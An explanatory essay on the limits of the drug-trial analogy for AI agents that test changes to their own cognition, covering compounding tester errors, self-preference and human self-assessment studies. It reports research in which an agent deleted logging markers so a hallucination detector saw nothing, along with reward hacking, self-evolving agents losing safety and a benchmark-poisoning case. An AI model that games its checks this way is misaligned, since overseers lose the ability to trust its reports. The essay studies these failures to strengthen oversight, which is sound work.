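# Where the drug-trial analogy breaks for agents testing their own cognition

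## What does a drug trial rely on, and how would an agent copy it?

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, memory or reasoning procedures. For example, an AI system might edit the program it runs on or adjust its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine how it responds. Such a change can make the agent reason worse as easily as better, and inspecting the change often won't show which. Drug developers face a similar problem. They can't tell whether a molecule will help patients just by examining it, so they try it on a few people, then on more, watch for harm, and withdraw it if harm appears. An agent could follow a similar procedure by trying the change on a copy of itself, widening the copy's use in stages, and going back to the old version if things turn out badly.

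An agent can copy much of the procedure of a drug trial, and parts of it work better for an agent than for a hospital. But a drug trial also relies on three conditions so ordinary that people rarely mention them: the people who judge the drug have not taken it, the treatment it is compared with stays the same throughout the trial, and someone outside the drug company can reject the drug.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

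Researchers first test a new drug in laboratories and on animals, looking for basic signs of danger. In the United States, the developer must then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, before giving the drug to people. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, study plans and any earlier human data. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, the agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a "clinical hold". These holds, which delay or stop a trial, are rare.

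Trials on people then run through three phases. In Phase 1, researchers test how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what the drug does there, using 20 to 100 people over several months. In Phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients who have the disease, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. That is too few people to show whether the drug is beneficial, so researchers use the results mainly to design the next trial. In Phase 3, they test whether the drug is beneficial in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. They compare it with an existing treatment, a placebo or both, as the Merck Manual describes, and assign patients to groups at random so that healthier patients do not collect in one group.

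By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% of those get through Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those get through Phase 3. That leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that entered, even though all of them had looked promising enough in the laboratory to justify the expense of trials. If nearly every change an agent thought of passed its own trials, the agent would have reason to examine those trials closely.

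After Phase 3, the regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5* that information about a drug's safety cannot be complete at approval, because some harms emerge only over months or years on the market. It therefore collects reports of problems after approval, and can add warnings or take stronger measures. It also generally requires a developer to get approval before changing an approved drug's formulation or dosage strength. This rule would be awkward for an agent that intends to alter itself often, because approval of one version would not automatically cover the next.

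Several parties share this work. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard for trials on people, defines the sponsor as the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing a trial. The investigator, usually a doctor, runs the trial at a particular site and looks after the patients there. Both may hope that the drug works, so a well-designed trial does not leave certain judgements to them. Blinding hides from one or more parties which patient received which treatment. A committee of blinded assessors can review the outcomes that investigators report, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. Under the guideline, this committee should stay blinded even when the doctors are not. A data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results at intervals and recommends that the sponsor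 continue, modify or stop the trial. Because its members may see who received which treatment, the FDA expects them not to judge individual outcomes as well, as Clinical Leader (2024) reported.

In a drug trial, people who know something that could bias a judgement do not make that judgement. However, the sponsor still sets up both committees, and the monitoring committee can only make recommendations, while the regulator's refusal is binding.

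### The same trial, run by an agent on itself

Suppose an agent checks its own arguments before it acts on them. At each step of an argument, it searches for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and it accepts the step if it finds none within a set time. Because this is slow, the agent proposes changing its method. It would first estimate how plausible the argument's final conclusion is, then search for a long time if that conclusion looks doubtful and only briefly if it looks plausible.

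That is a sensible idea because it would save time, and a bad argument for a true conclusion often does little damage. But it could also do harm by letting through unsound arguments for false conclusions that look right. The agent does not know whether the benefit will outweigh the harm, so it runs a trial.

1. **Copying.** The agent stores a *frozen copy*, an exact version of itself that it can run again unchanged. It makes another copy and installs the new check there. This modified version, proposed but not yet adopted, is the *candidate*.
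2. **The protocol.** Before seeing any results, the agent fixes which arguments the candidate will face, what will count as harm, and how bad a score will mean rejection. Sponsors of drug trials write a protocol for the same reason, since it is too easy to find a flattering measure afterwards.
3. **Laboratory work.** The agent runs the new check by itself, detached from the rest of its reasoning, on arguments whose flaws it already knows.
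4. **Phase 1.** The whole candidate runs in isolation, on a machine with no route to the outside world. The question is tolerance, and "dose" has a natural counterpart here: how far the new check may shorten its search. The agent raises the dose gradually and watches for breakdowns, such as a candidate that accepts two arguments with contradictory conclusions.
5. **Phase 2.** The candidate works through a few hundred arguments of the kind the agent actually meets. Does the new check save time, and what does it let through? The agent uses the answers to settle the dose.
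6. **Phase 3.** Thousands of varied arguments go both to the candidate and to the *comparator*, the version against which the agent measures it. Here that is the frozen copy with the old check. Whatever scores the verdicts does not know which version produced them.
7. **The decision.** The *tester* accepts or rejects the candidate. The tester is whatever makes this judgement, whether a person, a separate program or part of the agent; machine-learning papers call it an evaluator. If it accepts, the candidate becomes the successor and the version before it the predecessor.
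8. **Wider use and surveillance.** The successor takes over a growing share of the agent's real work, beginning with arguments on which little depends, while the frozen copy rechecks a sample. If harm appears, the agent performs a *rollback*: it returns to the frozen copy.

Rollback has no full equivalent in medicine, where a doctor can stop a drug but cannot return the patient to an earlier state. However, rollback restores only the agent. If the successor signed a contract because of a bad argument, rolling back the agent does not cancel the contract.

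An agent that does all this alone fills every role in the trial. It proposes the change, runs the tests, scores the outcomes, monitors the totals, grants permission and lives with the result. Human institutions that test AI have not always separated these roles either. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician with clinical trial experience, matches the parties in drug development to their counterparts in AI development. It lists independent ethics committees, safety committees and auditors as "Not a standard" on the AI side.

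Separating the roles in a trial is useful even when everyone involved is honest. Blinding exists largely because honest doctors see improvement where they expect it. An agent that fills every role could also cheat, choosing easy arguments or skewing the scores to get its change approved regardless of merit. That is a separate problem, and we can set it aside by supposing that the agent sincerely wants an accurate result.

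### Where the agent is better placed

Differences between patients are much of the reason a drug trial has to be large. An agent can give the same argument to the candidate and the frozen copy, starting both from the same state. If it also fixes any randomness in its processing, any difference between the two verdicts comes only from the change. It can keep a complete record of how each version reached its verdict and replay any case that looks odd, whereas a trial's sponsor has to rely on what clinics write down and what patients remember.

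An agent could also repeat its Phase 3 many times, paying only for the computation. For drugs, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* puts safety and quality work at roughly 50 to 90% of development costs, and regulators feel pressure to require less of it. The FDA's patient guide still states that developers need two large controlled trials before they apply to sell a drug, but the agency's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains how they can rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind an approval from 2017 onward.

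A little arithmetic shows what this buys. Suppose a change causes harm with probability *p* on each argument, and the agent runs *n* independent arguments. The chance of seeing no harm at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*),

which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So a clean record over *n* runs lets the agent say, with 95% confidence, that the harm is rarer than about 3 in *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand patients, the top of the FDA's range for Phase 3, can rule out a harm that strikes more than one person in a thousand. Three hundred thousand arguments can rule out a harm that strikes more than once in a hundred thousand, and for an agent that might be an afternoon's work.

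The calculation needs test arguments that resemble the ones the agent will meet later. It also needs a tester that recognises harm, a requirement that is easier to overlook. Suppose the tester notices only one bad verdict in ten. Then a clean record over 3,000 runs shows that noticed harms are rarer than one in a thousand, but harms of all kinds could still be as common as one in a hundred. More runs lower both limits, but the second remains ten times the first. If the tester never notices some type of harm, no number of runs will reveal it. A tester might overlook the new check's most likely failure, which is an unsound argument for a conclusion that looks right.

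### Three assumptions

A drug trial assumes that an outside regulator can keep the drug off the market, because even a sincere and careful sponsor can be wrong. For an agent, the equivalent would be an outside authority: a person or body that can refuse or reverse a change to the agent's cognition and that the change does not alter. None of the eight steps provides one, so an agent working alone can follow them all and still be the only one able to refuse the change.

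The trial also assumes that the comparator doesn't change. A placebo is the same this year as last, and so is the chemistry of an established drug. Over a long series of trials, however, treatments can gradually get worse if each slightly worse one becomes the comparator for the next. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains this problem, which statisticians call bio-creep. The original drug usually remains available to check against, but an agent replaces its working version with every change it adopts, and would naturally compare the next candidate with the latest version.

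Finally, a drug trial assumes that the treatment does not alter the tester. A blood-pressure drug acts on the patient's arteries and does not affect the assessor's eyesight. The assumption does not fully hold in some trials that rely on patients' own reports, since a drug for depression acts on the same mind that the patient uses to fill in the questionnaire. But neither the people who analyse the questionnaires nor the regulator has taken the drug.

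How badly a self-modification breaks this last assumption depends on what the agent changes. If it gives itself a faster calculator or a better search engine, it still judges results as it did before, unless it uses that tool to judge them. A change to general reasoning, such as how the agent breaks a large problem into parts, is harder to keep separate from its judgment, because judging a trial is also a large problem that it breaks into parts. A change to the agent's testing faculty directly alters how it will read the results of later trials.

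AI research more often makes a different distinction. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides systems that improve in use into those that change their own state, such as their prompts, memory or weights, and those that only spend more computation on search, tools or verification, usually with no lasting effect on the model. Under that division, an extra round of checking on one hard problem needs no trial, because the checking ends with the problem. But the survey also describes mixtures of the two, in which a system learns how much computation to give each case. The new check is such a mixture, because it is a lasting rule about how much checking to do, and it belongs to the testing faculty.

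The first trial of a new check can still be sound, because the agent reads the results using its old check. The difficulty comes later, if the agent adopts the new check and then proposes an unrelated improvement to its planning. It runs a careful trial, gets good scores, and builds an argument that concludes "this candidate is safe". That conclusion looks plausible after such a trial, so the agent, now using the new check, searches the argument only briefly for a flaw.

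## What goes wrong when a modified agent tests the next modification?

Suppose the planning change was harmful, and the argument for its safety contained a flaw that the old check would have found but the new one misses. The agent adopts the change and plans a little worse. It also designs its trials a little worse, because choosing which cases to test a modification on is a kind of planning. The agent therefore tests the next modification with both a faulty check and worse planning, even though it followed its procedure honestly both times.

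In general, version *t* of the agent judges a candidate to replace it. If accepted, the candidate becomes version *t* + 1 and judges the next candidate. Drug regulation has no counterpart to that last step. A wrongly approved heart drug does not affect how the regulator reads next year's cancer trial, but for the agent, one bad acceptance can make the next one more likely.

A harmful change has this effect only if it reaches the tester, either directly, as with the new check, or through something testing relies on, as with planning. Damage can also reach the tester through examples. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that using previously selected outputs to revise an evaluator may reinforce its blind spots. A harmful change that doesn't reach the tester in any of these ways, such as one that spoils the agent's French when all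 its trials are in English, is no worse than a bad drug.

### How quickly errors can compound

Suppose that one in five proposed changes is harmful, and that the agent testing them wrongly accepts 5% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that each harmful change it accepts doubles this *miss rate*, up to 100%. At first, the chance that a given proposal is harmful and gets accepted is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, so the agent accepts its first harmful change after about 100 proposals on average. Its miss rate then rises to 10%, which shortens the average wait for the next harmful change to about 50 proposals.

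| Harmful changes accepted so far | Miss rate | Chance of accepting another, per proposal | Expected wait, in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 25 |
| 3 | 40% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 6.25 |
| 5 or more | 100% | 20% | 5 |

The worsening tester accepts its first five harmful changes within about 194 proposals, and after that it accepts every harmful change. A tester whose miss rate stays at 5% takes 500 proposals to accept five, and by then the worsening tester has accepted roughly 66.

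The first mistake comes more than halfway through the 194 proposals. An agent that reviewed its history at proposal 100 would probably find one harmful change or none, and could reasonably conclude that its procedure worked.

Doubling is a severe assumption, but the acceleration does not depend on it. If the first wait is *W* and each accepted harmful change multiplies the miss rate by *r*, the waits add up to

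*W* (1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + …),

which can never exceed *W* × *r*/(*r* − 1), however many terms there are before the miss rate reaches 100%. With doubling, that limit is twice the first wait. Suppose instead that each harmful change raises the miss rate by only a tenth of its current value. The tester then needs 32 such changes before it passes everything, and they arrive in about 1,050 proposals. A tester that never changed would take 3,200 to accept as many.

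The illustration also assumes that every harmful change damages the tester. If only one in ten does, the whole process takes ten times as long. The agent accepts about 50 harmful changes, five of which damage the tester, in some 1,940 proposals. With an unchanging tester, accepting that many would have taken 5,000 proposals. So keeping most changes away from the tester greatly delays the point at which it passes everything, but doesn't prevent it. The most important assumption is that damage makes the tester more lenient.

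### A tester can also become stricter, or better

Suppose an accepted change makes the agent too quick to find flaws in later ones. Its miss rate falls, so few harmful changes get through, but it also rejects many useful ones. As it accepts fewer changes, the tester itself changes more slowly. A change that made the agent more lenient would have the opposite effect.

That makes excessive strictness safer in one respect, but the agent may be unable to correct it. Any repair to an overly strict tester is another modification to be tested, and the tester will probably reject it. An agent with no other tester could stay as it is forever, with whatever faults it already had.

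Strict tests can reject good updates even when experimenters choose the strictness deliberately. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that store what they learn for use in later tasks. When safeguards limited which updates the agents kept, harmful commits fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Test verdicts at the time of selection agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, which is little better than chance if good and bad outcomes were about equally common. The safeguards provided some protection mostly by rejecting more updates, without becoming much better at distinguishing good ones from bad.

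A change can also improve the tester. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one component sets tasks, another solves them and a judge scores the solutions, and all three adapt as the process continues. It also tested the judge from each round on RM-Bench, an outside test of whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain in open-ended chat. The judge's adaptation was meant only to keep it suited to the latest solver, so this improvement was a side effect. The gain is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the change in the table above.

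Suppose that, in the same illustration, 2% of proposals would halve the miss rate and the agent accepts all of them. At a miss rate of 5%, the agent accepts one change that damages the tester and two that repair it per hundred proposals, so the tester tends to improve. At 10%, the two rates are equal. At 20%, the agent accepts four damaging changes per hundred proposals and still only two repairs. Starting from 5%, two early mistakes in a row are enough to push the miss rate above 10%, where damage is more frequent than repair. Luck in the first few hundred proposals could therefore leave one of two identical agents with an excellent tester and the other with a useless one. A low initial miss rate makes the bad outcome less likely, which is a good reason to put a lot of work into the tester before any self-modification begins.

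Freezing the tester doesn't fully solve the problem, because the candidates still change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reviews a robot-learning method that refits its scoring model on the robot's own attempts between rounds of training. Success on two physical tasks rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, beating training with the old scoring model by 8 to 12 percentage points. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that continuing to train an evaluator on out-of-date outputs could make it worse. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that exploit flaws in their scoring, warns that an evaluator and a worker that adapt closely to each other can settle into shared shortcuts unless something outside the pair corrects them.

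### Drift and fixed bias

*Tester drift* is a change over time in the tester's standard, so that the same candidate would later get a different verdict. A tester with a fixed bias gives the same wrong verdict every time. Gong and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that even a fixed evaluator can distort which changes survive. An agent that has kept frozen copies could tell drift from fixed bias by giving the same candidates to the earlier and later testers. If the verdicts differ, the tester has drifted.

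A rising miss rate is not enough to establish drift, because it depends on the harmful changes as well as on the tester. If a larger share of the harmful changes are of a kind the tester overlooks, its miss rate rises even though its standard stays the same.

A model can rate its answers more highly after training even though they are no more accurate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training rewarded the kinds of answer that the model accepted. Zhou also checked the answers against a key that was not used in training. After two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

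Most of this damage seems to come from a fixed bias that training exploited, rather than from the judge becoming more lenient as the model changed. When Zhou ran a frozen copy of the original judge on a smaller set of problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. Judges built on two unrelated models also accepted more of the wrong answers. The original judge already tended to accept answers that looked right, and training had produced more wrong answers of that kind. The agent's new check has the same bias by design.

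The effect is smaller when the model is wrong less often, because it has fewer errors to wrongly pass. In these runs, Zhou had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning and began with 84% of its answers correct. The gap between its own pass rate and its true accuracy was then under nine percentage points.

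Sometimes a fixed test misleads because it uses the wrong measure. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), by the clinical AI research group CLAI, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for finding symptoms in patient records. From one round to the next, the share of real cases it found swung between all and none. For brain fog after COVID, which affected 3% of the patients, it reached 95% accuracy while finding no cases. Accuracy was a poor guide because a system that calls every patient unaffected would score 97%. An agent that trusted this measure would have kept accepting a useless version of itself.

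Even a tester with no drift and no bias will accept some worthless changes because of chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when no proposal is any better than the original and the scores vary at random. The agent accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version did. The *i*-th score in a random sequence is the highest so far with probability 1/*i*, so after *N* proposals the expected number of acceptances is

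1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1).

Suppose an agent tests 99 modifications that have no effect on its performance, and adopts each one that beats the best score so far, including the original version's. If each score has an independent random error, the agent will adopt an average of 4.2 modifications. If the errors follow a bell curve, its best recorded score will also rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, with no real improvement. Testing the final version on fresh tasks would, on average, remove this false gain. But because the modified agent also judges the next modification, the adopted changes could matter even if they do nothing for its work, since any of them might shift the standard it applies to later candidates.

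### A good worker may be a poor improver

When an agent adopts a candidate version of itself, that version proposes and tests the next modifications. Its score on ordinary tasks may reveal little about how well it will do either job. Two self-improving coding systems make it possible to check part of this.

The Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with trials. Its system starts with one coding agent, a program built around a fixed language model. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version then attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and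 the most promising versions go on to 200.

After 80 such steps, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. At that pace, the 194 proposals in the illustration would take about five weeks.

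In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not edit the benchmarks or the rules for choosing agents. An agent that damaged itself could write worse proposals, but it could not make the benchmark more lenient. The system therefore shows only the half of the loop in which the modified agent makes the next modification. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always built on the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder to achieve. With the archive, the system could return to an older agent and try a different path, but without a fixed benchmark it would have had no sound way to choose which one.

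The fixed tester did not prevent gaming. In a separate run of 150 steps, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the language model from hallucinating tool use, such as writing out the results of tests it had never run. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code inserted into the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was hallucinated. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing while the hallucinations continued. Another agent did reduce the hallucinations but scored lower, 1.67 out of 2.

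The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. But the agents could still change the log the detector relied on. A fever drug that also altered thermometers would create a similar problem, because the doctor would apply the same standard to readings that no longer meant the same thing. Keeping the tester fixed therefore also requires keeping its evidence out of the agent's reach. This applies even to a sincere agent, which might tidy up its logging for good reasons and accidentally remove what the detector needs.

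The Darwin Gödel Machine's design assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested that assumption by comparing the score used to choose each agent in a finished run with the best result among its descendants. If the assumption held, the two would be strongly correlated. The correlations for two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best results.

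The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by the pooled results of its whole line of descendants. That measure's correlation with the best later result was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other, when estimates based on more tests counted for more. Part of its advantage may be statistical, because pooling many agents' results gives a less noisy number than one agent's score. On 60 software tasks, starting from 40%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues reran both on 60 tasks from a different benchmark in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Starting from 60%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, so the choice of measure again made little difference to the final score.

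Both systems tested candidates with fixed benchmarks, so neither experiment measured how well an agent could judge a candidate. The weak correlation is evidence that an agent can work well without being good at improving itself. The same is probably true of judging, since a coding score measures judgement no more directly than it measures skill at self-improvement.

A swap test, as Chen and colleagues call it, measures an improver more directly. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then compare what each produces. In one study, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so self-improvement can produce better improvers. But of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four had made this comparison with equal budgets. The same design would work for testers if researchers gave an earlier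 and a later tester the same candidates with known faults.

An agent also can't assume that training one skill leaves the others alone. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one version of a small coding model to write programs, and a second version to also compare and repair its own programs using the same adjustable weights. The second version's pass rate on training problems rose from 59% after the first round to 70% after the sixth, but its score on an unrelated benchmark fell slightly below the original model's. At the same stage of training, the second version had moved about 34 times further from the original model's behaviour than the first had. The benchmark drop was fewer than four problems out of 164 in a single training run, so the shift in behaviour is better evidence than the lower score. Here, too, the tester was fixed,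 since rewards came from running the programs.

### Judging near-copies of itself

A candidate usually differs from its tester by a single change, so an agent that tests its own modifications is judging near copies of itself. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined models that ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. A model's own answer might really be the best, so the study compared each model's ranking of its answer with the rankings that a panel of other models gave the same answer. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the panel did. Knowing who had written each answer changed the bias by only about eight percent, and removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken it. Blinding works reasonably well on doctors but does little to reduce this bias, presumably because the judge responds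 to features of the answer itself.

Some apparent favouritism may be inability. A model that gets a hard question wrong may prefer its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Only the excess in the first rate counts as self-preference. When an agent tests itself, both inability and self-preference would lead it to pass errors it would have made itself, but they need different remedies. Making the tester more capable could fix the inability, but it might still prefer its own work.

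The preference extends beyond exact copies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, cites research in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves. In a comparison like the one in Phase 3, both versions closely resemble the tester, but the frozen copy is identical to it. A preference for its own work would favour the frozen copy, so this bias should make the agent too reluctant to change rather than too lenient towards its successors.

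Once the agent adopts a change, the successor becomes the tester, and self-preference favours it instead of its predecessor. If it later has to decide whether to roll itself back, it will compare its own work with its predecessor's and tend to prefer its own. Self-preference would therefore protect whichever version is currently running, including one that should never have been adopted. Errors that both versions share are a separate problem, because comparing the versions will not reveal them.

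This reasoning goes further than the experiments, which used judges that did not change during the study. The experiments show a bias that a tester could have from the start, not drift.

### Harm that persists across updates

Errors compound only if the effects of an accepted change last. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents that worked on household or web tasks and stored their experience in memory for later use. Every 20 steps in the household setting, the researchers measured how often attempts to make the agent behave harmfully succeeded. The success rate rose sharply early on and then stayed high. No model returned to its initial level of safety, and safety kept declining in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

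All the stored experience came from harmless tasks, so an agent that inspected each memory for dangerous content before keeping it would presumably have found nothing to reject. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) hypothesizes several causes of such losses, including safety training shallow enough to wear away and excessive confidence in the agent's own past experience. If the second hypothesis is right, it is a particular problem for self-testing, because a history of successful changes would make the agent less careful about the next one.

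The household and web experiments used a fixed outside measure of safety and did not track the agents' ability to judge further updates. They show lasting harm, but not that one harm made the next more likely. In most of these runs the damage came early and levelled off, whereas in the illustration mistakes are rare at first and then become increasingly frequent. A one-time, lasting loss of caution would explain the experimental results just as well as a worsening tester would.

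Damage can also outlast the conditions that caused it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent can edit both its tools and the procedure by which it proposes improvements. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report that Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in such a system's benchmark. The tasks involved self-signed certificates, which a secure program should normally refuse because nobody else vouches for the server's identity. The system learned an instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. That benchmark evidently did not penalise the insecure code enough to remove the instruction. The benchmark again did the testing, so the agent's own standards did not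 help the error get through.

Fewer experiments include the whole loop. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and counted 14 in which the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guidelines or tests. The counts are approximate, because an AI assistant did much of the initial classification and a human check overturned a fair number of its decisions. Some systems have outside controls on these changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, checks replacement graders against fixed answers or human labels. Eight of the 14 report no fixed outside reference.

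Those eight come closest to an agent that has only its own tester to rely on, but their scores are also the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that when a judge changes between rounds, its scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, so they can rise just because the standard changed. An agent inside the loop would see its scores rise whether its candidates improved or its tester became more lenient, and it would have to use that same tester to tell which had happened.

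## Can an agent notice that its own judgement has got worse?

People face a similar problem when a drug or a lack of sleep affects the mind they use to judge themselves. Their case is easier to study than an agent's, because researchers can score a person's work separately. The score often doesn't match the person's own opinion of the work.

### What people on stimulants think of their own work

Amphetamine raised this worry in the 1940s, when armies were giving it to soldiers. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, cite a 1947 report that people who had taken the drug usually rated its effects more favourably than the experimenter did. They also describe a 1964 trial in which people overestimated their performance on a calculus test with or without amphetamine, but by more with it.

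Ilieva and colleagues tested 46 healthy adults aged 21 to 30. Each took 20 mg of mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) in some sessions and an identical-looking placebo in others. Thirteen measures covered memory, self-control, creativity and reasoning, and the drug did not improve the average score on any of them. The trial had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on any single measure, so a large benefit is unlikely.

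Participants also rated how the capsule had affected their performance, from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect. The average was 55.2 after the drug and 50.3 after the placebo, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. More seriously, people who felt sharper were no more likely to have improved. Across the tasks combined, the correlation between felt and measured improvement was −0.06. Someone who used that feeling to decide whether to keep taking Adderall would have been choosing almost at random, with a slight bias in favour of the drug.

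A drug can also improve people's performance while making them overestimate it. *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation* (Baranski and Pigeau, 1997) compared 300 mg of modafinil, which keeps people awake, with 20 mg of d-amphetamine and a placebo. People on modafinil became overconfident about their performance, while those on amphetamine did not. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) tested the same doses on 41 military subjects working without sleep. Those on either drug did better than the placebo group at reaction time, logical reasoning and short-term memory.

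An agent's modification could likewise improve its work while making it a worse judge of the next candidate.

Later modafinil trials are less clear. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people stayed awake overnight and then drove a simulator. Modafinil helped them keep to their lane, but had less effect on their speed control, reaction time and tendency to leave the road. They rated their driving more highly on modafinil, and may have been overconfident on short trips. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance* found that sleep-deprived people's self-ratings correlated modestly with their reaction times on placebo, but not on modafinil. This may be because modafinil kept nearly everyone's reactions fast, leaving little variation for the ratings to track, rather than because it damaged their self-assessment.

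Self-assessment can also miss an improvement. PsyPost's *Neuroscience study indicates the narcolepsy drug modafinil enhances cognitive control* (2020) reported a trial in which modafinil improved healthy participants' measured performance without changing how well they thought they had done. An agent therefore can't correct for a modification by subtracting a standard amount of overconfidence. It has to measure how each change affected its judgement.

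### Declines that stop feeling like declines

Sleep loss resembles repeated self-modification more closely than one dose of a drug does, because the damage accumulates. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment in which healthy adults living in a laboratory had limited time in bed for 14 nights. Thirteen people had four hours a night, 13 had six and nine had eight. They took a set of tests every two hours while awake, including a ten-minute vigilance test. The researchers counted lapses, responses that took more than half a second. Lapses increased over the two weeks, most in the four-hour group and least in the eight-hour group.

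However, the participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose when the restriction began and increased only slightly after that. The ratings did not differ clearly between people who had four hours in bed and those who had six. By the end, even the six-hour group performed as badly on some measures as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but they seemed largely unaware of it.

People may notice a sudden drop in their judgement and then come to treat their new state as normal. If an agent's sense of its own reliability works similarly, many small losses would be harder for it to notice than one large loss, even if the total damage were the same.

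Van Dongen and colleagues also recorded brain waves that normally indicate sleepiness. These did not build up more in the groups that slept less, even though performance steadily worsened. So a measurement that doesn't depend on the person's opinion can still miss the decline if it measures the wrong thing. An agent might monitor how long its check takes, or how often its conclusions contradict each other, and see no change while its verdicts got worse.

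Picking out the people who feel fine doesn't help much either. *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation* (Leproult, 2003) found that people differ consistently in how alert they feel without sleep and in how alert they are, but that the two are unrelated. Likewise, an agent that runs several candidates can't identify the least damaged one by asking each how reliable it feels.

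### How trials avoid relying on the participant's judgement

Researchers who test these drugs collect participants' opinions, but they use tasks with right answers to decide whether the drug works. In one task, Ilieva and colleagues asked participants to find a word that linked three others. The right answers didn't depend on what the participant had taken, and a wrong answer scored nothing, however confident the participant was.

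An agent can notice that its judgement has got worse if it has problems with known answers to test itself on. This is harder for the judgements that matter most in a trial, such as whether a set of test cases was varied enough or whether an odd result deserves another look. These often have no known answer, so somebody has to judge whether the agent got them right.

Participants in the Adderall trial didn't know which capsule they had taken, and still rated the drug more highly. Because blinding kept their expectations from causing that difference, the researchers could attribute it to the drug, but blinding couldn't undo the drug's effect on their judgement. Blinding can also fail, because people can sometimes feel which drug they have taken. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, participants identified their treatment correctly slightly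 more than half the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing among modafinil, caffeine and placebo. Even if an agent hid the labels from itself perfectly, it would still judge the results with whatever faculty the modification had changed.

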